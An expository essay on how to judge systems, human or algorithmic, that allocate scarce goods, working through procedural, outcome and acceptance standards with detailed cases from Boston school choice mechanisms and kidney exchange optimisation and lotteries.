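# Process, outcome or acceptance: how to judge AI systems that allocate scarce goods

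## Three standards for judging who gets a scarce good

Some goods cannot go to everyone who has a claim to them. A transplant team with one donor kidney and forty suitable patients has to leave thirty-nine waiting. A popular school has more applicants than places, and two traders on a stock exchange may bid the same price for shares that only one can have. Institutions have long settled such cases with committees, queues, points and lotteries, and they increasingly use software. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) reports that institutions now use AI to help allocate goods such as housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations.

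An allocator is any system, human or machine, that decides who receives a scarce good. People judge allocators mainly by the procedure they follow, the results they produce, and whether those affected accept their decisions. An allocator can meet one of these three standards and fail another. A fair lottery may give a kidney to a patient whose body rejects it within weeks. A surgeon who bypasses the waiting list may add more years of life than following it would have, and patients who don't know about it may be content.

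Whoever allocates a scarce good usually doesn't decide how much of it is available. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) warns against treating an efficient ranking of claimants as a reason to cut the supply, because scarcity can lead to stark disparities in who gets served.

### The parts of an allocator

An allocator has up to four parts. The inputs are reported facts and preferences, such as a child's address and ranked list of schools, a patient's tissue type and days on the waiting list, or a trader's price. A rule turns these into a decision. Sometimes a random draw breaks ties or makes the whole decision. The output is an allocation, a list of who gets what. In economics, a mechanism is a fixed rule that turns participants' reports and priorities into an allocation. A priority is a published ranking of claimants, for example by distance to a school.

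A problem can arise in one part of an allocation system while the others work properly. In the United States in the early 1990s, candidates for donor organs collected points both for medical criteria and for time on the waiting list. In a review of *Local Justice*, a book by the social theorist Jon Elster, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) reports that doctors began listing unborn fetuses. Many would not suffer from their organ defects until birth, so they gained priority by building up waiting time while still healthy. As a result, organs went to different patients than the rule's makers had intended. The listing rules were then changed.

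The draw can also fail to be random. In the American draft lottery of 1940, with serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Chance alone would produce that less than once in 15 × 10⁴⁰ attempts, according to later statistical work cited in *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987). Poor physical mixing spoiled the 1970 draft lottery in a similar way.

Machine learning mostly changes the rule. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three kinds of automation. Programmers may turn officials' written rule into code, as many agencies do for benefit claims. The rule stays a written one, though programmers can mistranslate it or fill its gaps with guesses. An institution may instead train a model to imitate its staff's past judgements, such as the grades teachers gave to essays. Or it may choose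 a target, such as applicants' future college grades, and have software learn from past records which facts predict that target and how much weight to give each. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this third kind predictive optimization.

When an institution trains a model, nobody writes down how much each criterion should count. Under predictive optimization, the people in charge argue about the target instead of the criteria, which has the advantage of making them state their goal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a study of housing assistance by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely made their reasons explicit. The drawback of predictive optimization is that need, desert and everything else the institution cares about have to fit into one target. A weighted sum of several goals soon becomes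 unwieldy, and few people ever debate it.

A model can also be used before the rule is applied, to establish the facts the rule depends on. Transplant services use the MELD score to measure how severe a patient's liver disease is, and homelessness services have used a questionnaire score, the VI-SPDAT, to measure vulnerability. Das suggests that models trained on administrative records could capture what such scores are meant to measure, for example by predicting whether a household will remain housed. A model would then determine who counts as neediest, but people who read only the written rule ("neediest first") would miss the change because its wording would stay the same.

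### Procedure, outcome, acceptance

By the procedural standard, an allocation is right if the allocator followed a fair rule, whatever the result. Such a decision has procedural legitimacy, which is the standing a decision gets from how it was made. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies groups of AI agents that learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. It states the procedural view for artificial systems in general: "the critical question is not what was decided, but how". In its model, a fair process gives every agent an equal voice. Some theories of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also use a procedural standard.

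The outcome standard judges an allocator by what happens to people afterwards. It needs an outcome target, such as life-years gained or equal rates between groups, which an AI system can maximise or satisfy. Under this standard, an allocation rule is only a means to that target and should be replaced if another rule achieves it better.

Acceptance, which sociologists also call sociological legitimacy, means that the people affected by a decision regard it as rightful or abide by it. People can abide by a decision without regarding it as rightful, as a patient might with the waiting list of the only hospital within reach.

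### Rawls on procedures and results

The usual terms for how a procedure relates to its result come from Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*. They depend on whether the right result can be defined without reference to the procedure and, if so, whether there is a procedure that is sure to reach it.

Several people want to divide a cake, and all agree that equal slices are fair. If one of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece, the cutter will make the slices equal, since the others would take any larger slice first. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because there is an independent criterion for a fair division and the procedure guarantees that the result meets it. He thinks it is rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

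A criminal trial also has an independent criterion for the right outcome, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. No rules of evidence can guarantee that result, so a court can convict an innocent man even when everyone involved does their job properly. Rawls calls such arrangements imperfect procedural justice.

In pure procedural justice, a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it, and there is no separate standard to compare it with. For example, if players bet voluntarily, at odds that favour nobody, and no one cheats, the money they hold at the end is fairly theirs, however unequal the sums. *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* entry *Procedural justice* (2015) uses the example of a lottery, which is closer to the allocation of kidneys or school places than betting is.

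Pure procedural justice requires that somebody actually carried out the procedure, which matters a good deal for verification. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility does not justify a particular distribution. Similarly, a list of lottery winners does not show that a lottery took place. Bad mixing can show up over thousands of draws, as it did in 1940, but not in a single winner.

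The outcome standard assumes imperfect procedural justice. Rawls puts utilitarianism in this class because a utilitarian already has a measure for judging every distribution, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and treats institutions as more or less imperfect ways to achieve it. The procedural standard, in its strict form, assumes pure procedural justice. Market designers, the economists who build matching and trading rules, often aim for perfect procedural justice instead. They name a property that every allocation should have and prove that their rule delivers it, though the proof doesn't show whether the property is worth having. For example, under deferred acceptance, a common rule for assigning school places, no child would rather have a place held by someone with lower priority for it.

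Acceptance fits the scheme less well. It resembles the trial in form, because its criterion, what people think, is independent of the procedure, and no procedure is sure to satisfy it. But this criterion is a fact about attitudes, and a court that aimed only at verdicts the public would believe would not be trying to find out who committed the crime.

Defenders of lotteries and queues should be careful about citing Rawls, who applied pure procedural justice to the basic institutions of a society. He treated dividing a given stock of goods among known people with known needs as a separate problem, "allocative justice", in which, he wrote, "Justice becomes a kind of efficiency, unless equality is preferred." Allocating a spare kidney seems to be such a case. But Rawls's allocative case assumes that nobody has a prior claim on the goods, and a patient who has waited five years under a published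 rule arguably has one. And where several patients are equal in every relevant respect, no independent criterion is left for choosing between them, so a lottery among them is a case of pure procedural justice, just as a fair bet is.

### Being entitled to decide and being believed

The word legitimacy has two meanings, descriptive and normative, that writers on algorithms often conflate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive meaning to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it. Normative legitimacy is a moral entitlement to decide.

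An example adapted from Elster shows that having the right to make an allocation differs from having it accepted. Ten of twenty pupils can receive some good, and a string of ten ones and ten zeros, matched to the class in alphabetical order, determines which ten. Suppose the school has authorised the teacher only to hold an honest draw. An unbiased machine happens to produce alternating zeros and ones, so every second pupil wins. The teacher was entitled to make this allocation, but the pupils suspect a trick. Now suppose she instead makes up an irregular string that suits her favourites and tells the class that the machine produced it. The pupils accept the allocation, although she had no right to impose it.

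This mistake is common. Elster cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which twenty marbles go at random to five children. Subjects thought the split 4-4-4-4-4 less likely than 4-4-5-4-3, although the even split is a quarter more likely than that particular uneven one. Elster concludes that fairness depends on people *thinking* the device is unbiased. Taken literally, that makes the rigged string fair as long as the rigging stays secret, which Rawls's condition rules out.

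The same gap exists outside classrooms. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect automated decisions to widen the gap because the systems are often proprietary, look objective, and become harder to question as people get used to them.

Stone and Mittelstadt raise a further objection to all three standards: who holds a power is a separate question from how they use it and what for. You might manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, with care and by sound methods, but you would still have no right to take over the account. On this view, a hospital's software could follow an impeccable rule, save more lives than any rival and have wide support, and someone could still fairly ask why its vendor gets to set the policy.

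Not everyone agrees that good results leave this question open. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is normally justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would on their own. If Raz is right, evidence that an allocator serves its subjects well helps establish its entitlement. The example of the friend's money weighs against treating such evidence as sufficient, but that money already belongs to someone. Nobody owns the donor kidney in the same sense, and somebody has to decide who gets it.

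### Local justice

Theories of justice for whole societies give little direct guidance to a transplant team. In *Local Justice* (1992), Elster studied how particular institutions, such as universities, draft boards, adoption agencies, immigration authorities and employers laying off staff, allocate goods and burdens. He mainly wanted to describe and explain what they do.

*Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007) sets out the principles Elster found institutions using to allocate scarce goods. Some are egalitarian, such as equal shares, lotteries and taking turns. Others are based on time, such as queues, waiting lists and seniority. Institutions also allocate by status, including age, residence and family ties, or by individual need, merit or expected benefit. Elster calls mixed principles "the virtually exceptionless rule in local justice", and the American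 points system for allocating organs, which combines medical criteria with waiting time, is typical. Lists from bioethics overlap with Elster's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) names maximising benefit, treating people equally, promoting instrumental value and putting the worst off first.

Even a principle that sounds precise can point to different people. An "efficient" use of one kidney might mean giving it to the patient least likely to reject it. It might mean gaining the most years off dialysis, which favours the young, or keeping treatment costs down, which favours those who can return to paid work. Das shows how much turns on the wording when an institution allocates by welfare. Write *w* for a person's welfare as a single number, and suppose three patients compete for one treatment:

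| Patient | *w* without treatment | *w* with treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The rule of greatest need gives the good to A, who has the lowest *w* beforehand. The rule of best final state gives it to C, as when a selective school admits children who would excel anywhere. The rule of greatest gain, used in battlefield triage, gives it to B. Das does not rank the three rules. Transplant services commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones earlier might do more good overall. One reason Das gives is that people fear living in a society that could abandon them.

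A published principle may also have a hidden purpose. In the 1920s Yale sought geographical diversity among its students. The policy was neutral on its face, but Elster describes it as a deliberate way of admitting fewer Jewish applicants from New York. An auditor could have confirmed that the admissions office applied the policy to every file without discovering that purpose.

The evidence needed to verify an allocator therefore depends on the standard. To check whether it followed the rule, a reviewer needs the inputs, the rule and a record of any lottery draw. To judge outcomes, the reviewer has to compare the result with what some other rule would have done for the same people, and nobody observes how most of them would have fared under that other rule. To judge acceptance, the reviewer can ask people whether they accept the allocation or watch what they do, but also needs to know what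 they have been told.

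## School choice: priorities, honest reporting and the cost of both

Many school districts let parents rank several public schools and assign places using these rankings and each school's priorities. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the priorities Boston used in the early 2000s. Pupils who already attended a school, or one that fed into it, came first. Next came children who had a sibling there and lived within walking distance, then other siblings, then other children within walking distance, and then everyone else. A lottery number broke ties within each group. At most schools, walking distance counted for only half of the seats.

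### Three rules for the same lists

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned pupils to schools using a rule that economists call the Boston mechanism. Each school first gives seats to the pupils who listed it first, in order of priority, until it runs out of seats or of such pupils. Those places are final. The district then fills any remaining seats from pupils' second choices, then their third, and so on. According to *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024), college admissions in China and school systems in Beijing, Barcelona and Charlotte have used the same rule or variants of it.

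Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, keeps every place provisional until the end. Each pupil applies to her first choice. Each school holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and each school compares its new applicants with the pupils it is already holding. It again keeps those with the highest priority, regardless of how high they ranked the school, so it may drop someone it was holding. When there are no more rejections, the places become final.

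Suppose three schools have one seat each, and three pupils have these preferences:

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Cy | Y | X | Z |

School X ranks Ana first, then Cy, then Ben. School Y ranks Ana first, then Ben, then Cy. Z takes whoever is left.

Under the Boston mechanism, if everyone is honest, Ana and Ben both apply to X and Ana gets it. Cy is the only one to list Y first, so he gets Y. In the second round Ben applies to Y, but it is full, so he ends up at Z. If Ben had listed Y first, his higher priority than Cy's would have won him the place.

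Under deferred acceptance, X holds Ana and rejects Ben, while Y holds Cy. Ben then applies to Y, which drops Cy for Ben. Cy applies to X, which rejects him because Ana has higher priority, and he ends up at Z. Ana stays at X, and Ben gets Y with an honest list.

A third rule, top trading cycles, lets pupils trade their priorities. Every pupil points to her favourite school among those with seats left, and every school points to the remaining pupil with the highest priority. These pointers always form at least one circle. Each pupil in a circle gets the school she points to, and the process repeats with those who remain. Here Ana and X point to each other, then Ben and Y do, and Cy gets Z. Deferred acceptance gives the same assignment here, but the two rules can differ when pupils want to use each other's priorities.

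### No place lost to someone with lower priority

After the honest round of the Boston mechanism, Cy holds a seat that Ben wanted and for which Ben had higher priority. Economists call this justified envy. An allocation is stable if nobody has justified envy and no pupil would rather have a seat that was left empty. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable allocation, and every pupil likes it at least as much as any other stable one.

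Stability is fairly easy to verify with the records. An auditor who has the lists, priorities and lottery numbers can check, for each pupil, who got into the schools she preferred to her own. Ben's parents can't do this unless the district shows them Cy's record.

Reproducing a whole assignment is harder. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran Boston's rule on the district's data for 2001–02, they got a different result for 8.3% of kindergarten applicants and 5.9% of ninth-grade applicants. They attributed this partly to staff placing some pupils by hand, inconsistent definitions of a sibling, and unwritten policies. The published rule therefore described what Boston did well for most children, but not for all of them.

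### Honest families and shrewd ones

Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for pupils: none of them can gain by misreporting their preferences. Ben can safely list X first because, if X rejects him, Y will still consider him on his priority. Under the Boston mechanism, he loses his chance at Y if he lists X first and is rejected.

In the example, Ben loses Y to Cy, who is also honest. But suppose Cy likes X best too, knows Ana will get it, and lists Y first for that reason. The forms are the same as before, so Cy still gets Y and Ben still gets Z. If Cy had been honest, all three would have applied to X, and Ben would have got Y ahead of him in the second round. The district cannot tell whether Cy is being honest, because he hands in the same list either way.

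In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) analyse the Boston mechanism when some families are sincere and others are sophisticated, meaning that they submit whichever list serves them best given everyone else's. Sincere pupils in effect drop behind all the sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. The mechanism's equilibria, in which no sophisticated family could do better by changing its list, are exactly the allocations that are stable under these altered priorities. In the best equilibrium, sophisticated pupils do at least as well as under deferred acceptance. They also have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves, because none of them gains, and some may lose, if a sincere pupil becomes sophisticated. A sincere pupil can still gain from the Boston mechanism at another sincere pupil's expense, as the honest Cy does.

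In Boston, some sophisticated parents organised as the West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members. It met before each admissions season and advised parents either to put an undersubscribed school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. The district's own guide also suggested considering less popular schools. In 2005 the group's leader opposed the reform, pleading, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources". Pathak and Sönmez, who quote the plea, suggest that the group may have wanted to keep its advantage. In the model, the switch would have left no family worse off if all families had been sophisticated.

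The data are consistent with this picture, although nobody could observe families' true preferences. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school, was the first choice of 151 applicants and the second choice of only 45. Those 45 had no chance, because applicants who listed the school first had already filled it. Such a drop could also arise if families wanted quality first and a short journey second, but it was much smaller at popular schools that gave no priority for walking distance, which suggests that parents were responding to the odds. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also found 391 elementary applicants who listed oversubscribed schools as their top two choices and had no priority at the first beyond a lottery number. Of these, 29% got none of their choices.

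Many such failures were avoidable. Among 159 elementary pupils who had listed more than one school but got no place through the mechanism, 64% would have got into a school on their list if they had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top. This figure assumes that only one family changes its list at a time. If all of them had done so together, some would have competed for the same places.

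The same incentives make the share of applicants who receive their stated first choice an unreliable measure of results, though commentators often cite it as proof that a system works. In Boston, that share was between 77% and 86%, depending on the grade. A family that expects to get a particular school can list it first, so a district could report that nearly everyone got a "first choice" when hardly anyone got the school they liked best. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega, 2025) shows that in large markets with random preferences, 63% of pupils get their favourite school under the Boston mechanism if everyone is honest. In any equilibrium of strategic families, that share falls towards zero as the market grows. Real families are neither all honest nor all perfect strategists, so the share of Boston applicants who got their true favourite is unknown.

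On 20 July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, had told the committee that the most compelling argument for it was that families could list their true choices "without jeopardizing their chances". He also said that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. Staff wanted to give parents simple advice and to have honest lists for planning, because Boston was then debating whether to redraw its school zones and couldn't tell from the old lists where families hoped to go. Some parents had said at a hearing that they resented having to strategise, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that this reduced trust in the school system.

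The economists who assembled this evidence had also proposed the new rules, and their evidence about fairness between social groups is modest. Among the pupils who made the most damaging mistake and stayed in the public schools, the shares who were black or received subsidised lunches were only slightly higher than among all applicants. There is much firmer evidence that families who misjudged their lists were worse off as a result.

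Theory also qualifies the claim that honest families gain from the switch. Pathak and Sönmez assume that each school ranks pupils strictly, with no ties. But Boston's priorities put many children in the same group, and families filled in their forms without knowing their lottery numbers. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) prove in *Playing on a Level Field* that in large markets with such coarse priorities, many sincere pupils may prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated ones may prefer deferred acceptance.

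*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) shows that the Boston mechanism can be better for pupils than deferred acceptance when judged before the lottery takes place. Two families with equal priority may both prefer X to Y, the first slightly and the second strongly. Under deferred acceptance, both list X first and have the same chance of getting it. Under the Boston mechanism, the first family may list Y first as a safe choice, which improves the second family's chance of getting X. Strategic lists carry information about how strongly families prefer a school, which an honest ranking leaves out.

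### What the guarantees cost

Respecting priorities can block a swap that would hurt nobody. If we change the example so that Ana prefers Y to X and school Y ranks Ben above her, deferred acceptance still puts Ana at X, Ben at Y and Cy at Z. Ana and Ben would each prefer the other's place, and swapping would leave Cy at Z. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because Cy has higher priority than Ben at X and would have justified envy if Ben got a place there. Top trading cycles makes the swap because Ana points to Y, Y points to Ben, Ben points to X and X points to Ana.

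Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, prove that such gains over the best stable allocation can never extend to every pupil at once, as long as nobody is forced into a school they would refuse. Many pupils can still gain. The paper simulates 250 lotteries using the lists that eighth-graders submitted for 2006–07 in New York, which adopted deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003. On average, about 4,300 pupils, or 5.5%, could have moved to a school they preferred without making anyone else worse off, if the city had given up stability. The moves would also have given about 34,900 pupils a complaint like Cy's.

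Whether to make those moves depends on what a priority is for. If it only serves to hand out scarce seats, Cy has lost nothing and the swap should go ahead. If it is a claim that Cy holds against other applicants, the district has passed over him for someone with a weaker claim. In a thesis on the ethics of economic design, van Basshuysen takes the second view for refugee matching, where he thinks fairness matters more morally than efficiency.

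New York also had a practical reason for stability, because some of its schools rank applicants themselves. If a school and a pupil prefer each other to their assigned matches, they can try to arrange a place outside the system. Under the old procedure, a school with room for 100 new pupils might declare only 40 seats and fill the others privately. More than 90% of the complaints in the simulation involved a type of programme that ranks its own applicants. Boston's schools do not rank anyone, so fairness was the only reason for stability there. Giving up stability in the same year's kindergarten assignment would have helped fewer than one pupil on average.

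Ensuring that pupils can't gain by misreporting their preferences can leave some of them at less preferred schools than necessary. Lotteries break ties between pupils with equal priority, and deferred acceptance then enforces the lottery order as strictly as it enforces sibling priority. About 1,500 more New York pupils could have moved to a school they preferred without making anyone else worse off or violating any priority except those set by lottery. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can sometimes leave pupils better off than deferred acceptance does while never leaving any worse off.

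The altered example shows why. Suppose the improved rule makes the swap, so that Ana gets Y when she lists Y, X, Z. If Ana would accept only Y and says so, deferred acceptance leaves her with no place and puts Ben at Y and Cy at X. The improved rule cannot make Ben or Cy worse off, so at most it lets them exchange seats, and Ana still has no place. She would do better to pretend that X and Z were acceptable too, because the longer list gets her Y. The 1,500 and the 4,300 are therefore upper estimates of what a district could gain by dropping a guarantee in this way. They are based on lists that families wrote when honesty was safe, and families might write different ones under another rule.

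The results also depend on how a district runs the lottery. New York officials thought it fairer for each pupil to draw a new number at every school, so that one bad draw wouldn't hurt a pupil's chances everywhere. On the 2006–07 lists, a single number for all schools gives about 32,100 pupils their first choice, compared with about 29,850 for separate numbers, but separate numbers leave nearly 190 fewer pupils without any place. The officials accepted the single number only after seeing simulations on their own applicants' lists.

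Boston had to decide whether to let families trade priorities. A community task force had first recommended top trading cycles, which allows such trades. At a public meeting in June 2005, the economists told the committee that a key question was whether anyone would mind two families trading priorities, even if a third child then lost out to one with lower priority. At first nobody seemed to mind, but opinion shifted over the following weeks. Payzant argued in a memo that sibling priority was meant for a particular child at a particular school and "should not be traded away", and that parents would find trading harder to understand. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues thought the second worry depended on how well the district explained the rule.

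### Justice in the priorities

Deferred acceptance enforces priorities more strictly than the Boston mechanism did. A child's priority at a school now counts against every other applicant, whereas before it counted only against pupils who had listed the school equally high. This is an improvement only if the priorities deserve enforcing. A preference for children who live nearby, for example, favours families who can afford a home near a good school. The proof that deferred acceptance is stable doesn't depend on the priorities being fair, and would hold even if the district ranked pupils by their parents' income.

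Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, uses the Boston reform to argue that mechanism design can bring a whole theory of justice into public policy without anyone having chosen it. She draws on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which describes a just society under favourable conditions, and non-ideal theory, which asks what to do when injustice already exists. She combines this with the idea from sociology that using economic models can make the world more like the models. On her account, the designs enact ideal theories, and the goals built into the mechanism diverge from those of policymakers. The contested question then looks technical, which makes it harder for people with moral objections to the policy to be heard.

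The economists' account gives her some support. Boston had used racial quotas in assigning pupils until 1999, but the "level playing field" of 2005 concerned a different inequality, between parents who could work the system and parents who couldn't. Both proposed rules used the priorities the district had already set. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also say that transparency helps by making parts of school assignment a technical matter rather than a political one, and by clarifying which issues politics still has to settle. One of these was the committee's decision about trading priorities. The debate about school zones also continued during the reform. So the designers in Boston narrowed the moral argument by taking the priorities as given, but also opened it by making the question of trading them explicit.

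Economists usually judge an allocation rule by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, considers this too narrow. Suppose a university could predict from students' demographic characteristics which courses they would choose. Li thinks it should still let them choose, even if this would hardly satisfy their preferences any better, because it is valuable for people to determine part of the outcome themselves. On this view, a judgement about a rule depends on the rule itself as well as its consequences.

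Li wants designers to work out what each rule leads to and state precisely the features that matter under reasonable moral theories, without settling which theory is right. They might say, for example, that a rule is efficient and respects liberty but does not protect privacy. Policymakers, the people affected and philosophers then decide how much each feature matters. Li calls this "informed neutrality". It can still rule out some demands. No rule can always respect priorities and also make every harmless swap, so a policymaker cannot be obliged to find one that does.

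Informed neutrality fits the choice between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles well. Each rule has a known property that the other lacks, and the committee could pick the one it valued more. Deferred acceptance also doesn't commit a district to Boston's priorities, since its guarantee of honest reporting still holds when a district adds racial quotas. Informed neutrality is a weaker answer to Hitzig's charge that designers decide which moral questions get asked. Li concedes that designers who name no criteria fall back on familiar ones, such as efficiency, and that nobody yet knows how to state some of the morally relevant features of markets precisely. A committee choosing from a list of well-defined properties is unlikely to consider those features.

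## Kidney exchange: optimisation, ties and lotteries

Many people with kidney failure know someone who would give them a kidney but can't, because their blood types are incompatible or the patient has antibodies that would attack the organ. Hospitals used to turn most of these donors away. In a kidney exchange, two such patients trade donors, so each receives a kidney from the other's donor. This resembles top trading cycles, in which pupils trade school priorities, but an exchange programme usually uses software to search for the set of trades that helps the most people.

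### Pairs, cycles and chains

A programme registers each patient and their incompatible donor as a pair. In a diagram of the possible trades, an arrow from one pair to another means that the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A cycle is a closed loop of arrows, in which each donor gives to the next patient. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who has no particular patient in mind. This donor gives to the patient in one pair, that patient's donor gives to the patient in another, and so on.

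All the operations in a cycle take place at the same time. Otherwise, as Roth, Sönmez and Ünver explain in *Pairwise kidney exchange* (2005), a donor could back out once his or her own patient had a kidney, and American law probably rules out a binding contract to donate later. A swap between two pairs therefore takes four surgical teams, and a cycle of three takes six. Chains can be longer because each pair receives a kidney before giving one, so no pair can give a kidney and get nothing back.

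An exchange plan is a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice. To find the best plan, the software gives every possible cycle or chain *c* a weight *w*(*c*) and a variable *x*(*c*), which is 1 if the plan uses it and 0 if not. It then solves this problem:

maximise the sum of *w*(*c*) · *x*(*c*) over all *c*, such that, for every pair, the *x*(*c*) of the cycles and chains containing it add up to at most 1.

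If every transplant counts as 1, the best plan serves the most patients. A programme could instead maximise the number of years the transplanted kidneys are predicted to last, which might favour different people. It can also give some transplants extra weight. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees often set these weights ad hoc and that the process is opaque. In the United States, the national exchange has based its weights partly on which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient once donated an organ.

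The limit on cycle length affects who gets a kidney. Suppose a patient with blood type AB, who can take a kidney of any type, has a donor with type O, who can give to anyone. Three other pairs are waiting: a type O patient whose donor is AB, a type O patient whose donor is A, and a type A patient whose donor is AB. If antibodies are no obstacle, the first pair can swap with any of these three, so a programme that allows only swaps could choose any one of them. But the last two pairs can also form a cycle of three with the first. If the programme allows such cycles and maximises the number of transplants, it will always choose this one, and the type O patient whose donor is AB will not get a kidney.

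The limit on cycle length also affects the total number of patients served. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, built 25 test pools of 200 pairs each from the records of an American exchange. Without chains, the best plans served an average of 35 patients when only swaps were allowed, and 47 when cycles of three were also allowed.

### When two plans are equally good

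Suppose pair B can swap with pair A or with pair C, but A and C cannot swap with each other. Either swap produces two transplants, one of them for B, and the formula ranks the two swaps equally. The software still returns one plan, and if it is deterministic, it returns the same one every time it runs on the same data. If that plan includes A, C has no chance of a transplant, although nobody decided that A should come first.

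Commercial software does behave like this. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, tested two widely used optimisation programs, Gurobi and CPLEX, on a school with three places left and five applicants, two of them twins who would come only together. The school could fill its places with the twins and one other applicant, or with the three others. With default settings, both programs left out the twins whatever order the applicants were entered in. A lottery could have given all five a 60% chance of a place by choosing the three other applicants 40% of the time and each of the three plans with the twins 20% of the time.

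Such ties affect many patients. In simulated kidney exchange pools of 70 pairs, Demeulemeester and colleagues found that an average of about 30 pairs were in some optimal plans but not others. Whether these patients got a kidney in that round depended on which optimal plan was chosen.

For pairs A, B and C, the fair lottery is a coin toss. B is certain to get a kidney, A and C each have a one-in-two chance, and the number of transplants is the same either way. But whether there is a tie depends on what the programme counts. If patient A is 30 and patient C is 70, the two plans produce the same number of transplants but probably not the same number of years of life.

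### The leximin lottery

A fair lottery is harder to identify in larger pools. Choosing each optimal plan with equal probability is unfair, since some people appear in more plans than others. In the school example, it would give the twins a 75% chance and everyone else 50%. Roth and colleagues proposed a leximin lottery, which raises the smallest chance of being served as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

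"Pairwise Kidney Exchange" (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005) considers only swaps between two patient-donor pairs and assumes that patients regard all compatible kidneys as equally good. American surgeons roughly agreed with the second assumption, because compatible kidneys from living donors lasted about equally long. Under these assumptions, all plans to which no patient can be added without dropping another serve the same number of patients. Choosing among these plans by lottery therefore does not reduce the number of transplants.

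Some patients, like B, get a kidney in every optimal plan. Those who can miss out fall into groups with a useful property: if any one member drops out, the rest can all swap among themselves. A group may have a single member, like A. A group of three can always serve two of its members, and it can serve the third if someone outside the group, like B, is free to swap. When several groups compete for too few outside partners, the highest chance that all their members can share is

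(patients − groups + partners) ÷ patients.

For A and C this gives (2 − 2 + 1) ÷ 2, or one half. In a larger example from Roth and colleagues, a lone patient and two groups of three compete for one partner, so each of the seven patients has a chance of (7 − 3 + 1) ÷ 7, or 5/7. The lottery achieves this by giving the partner to the lone patient five times in seven and to each group of three once in seven, because each group can already serve two of its members without the partner. The method finds the competing groups with the lowest shared chance, fixes that chance, sets those groups and their partners aside, and repeats the search among the rest.

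No other lottery spreads patients' chances more evenly than the leximin lottery. The smallest chance, the sum of the two smallest, the sum of the three smallest and so on are all at least as large under it as under any alternative. It also gives patients no reason to hide a willing donor or refuse a compatible kidney. A family might still hold back a brother's offer until it knows that a parent's kidney won't do, but for reasons unrelated to the lottery.

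The software can instead go down a priority list, including each patient it can without dropping anyone higher up. This serves as many patients as the lottery does, and families can still safely be honest. Serving a higher-ranked patient never shuts out more than one lower-ranked patient. Roth and colleagues expected transplant centres to like this version because the centres already used priorities for kidneys from deceased donors. The choice between giving C an even chance and a place on a list therefore can't be made on grounds of efficiency.

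### Longer cycles and the price of fairness

Once a programme allows cycles of three, a fair lottery may cost transplants. In an example from Chang and colleagues, pair 2 can either swap with pair 1 or form a cycle of three with pairs 3 and 4. Any chance for pair 1 comes at the expense of two other patients. The price of fairness is the share of the best possible total that a programme gives up in order to be fair, and it depends here on how the programme measures fairness:

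| What the lottery maximises | Chance for pair 1 | Chance for pairs 3 and 4 | Expected transplants | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transplants | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Product of everyone's chances | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 | 11% |
| Smallest chance (leximin) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 17% |

In a large pool the loss of transplants is much smaller. Chang and colleagues prove that, however large the pool, any pair that belongs to some cycle of two or three can be included in a plan with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum. Suppose the best plan leaves out a patient who could form a cycle with two others, each already in a separate cycle of three. Breaking up both cycles takes kidneys away from six patients and the new cycle gives kidneys to three, a net loss of three. In about half of the 25 test pools, plans at most one transplant short of the maximum were enough to give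 every such pair some chance.

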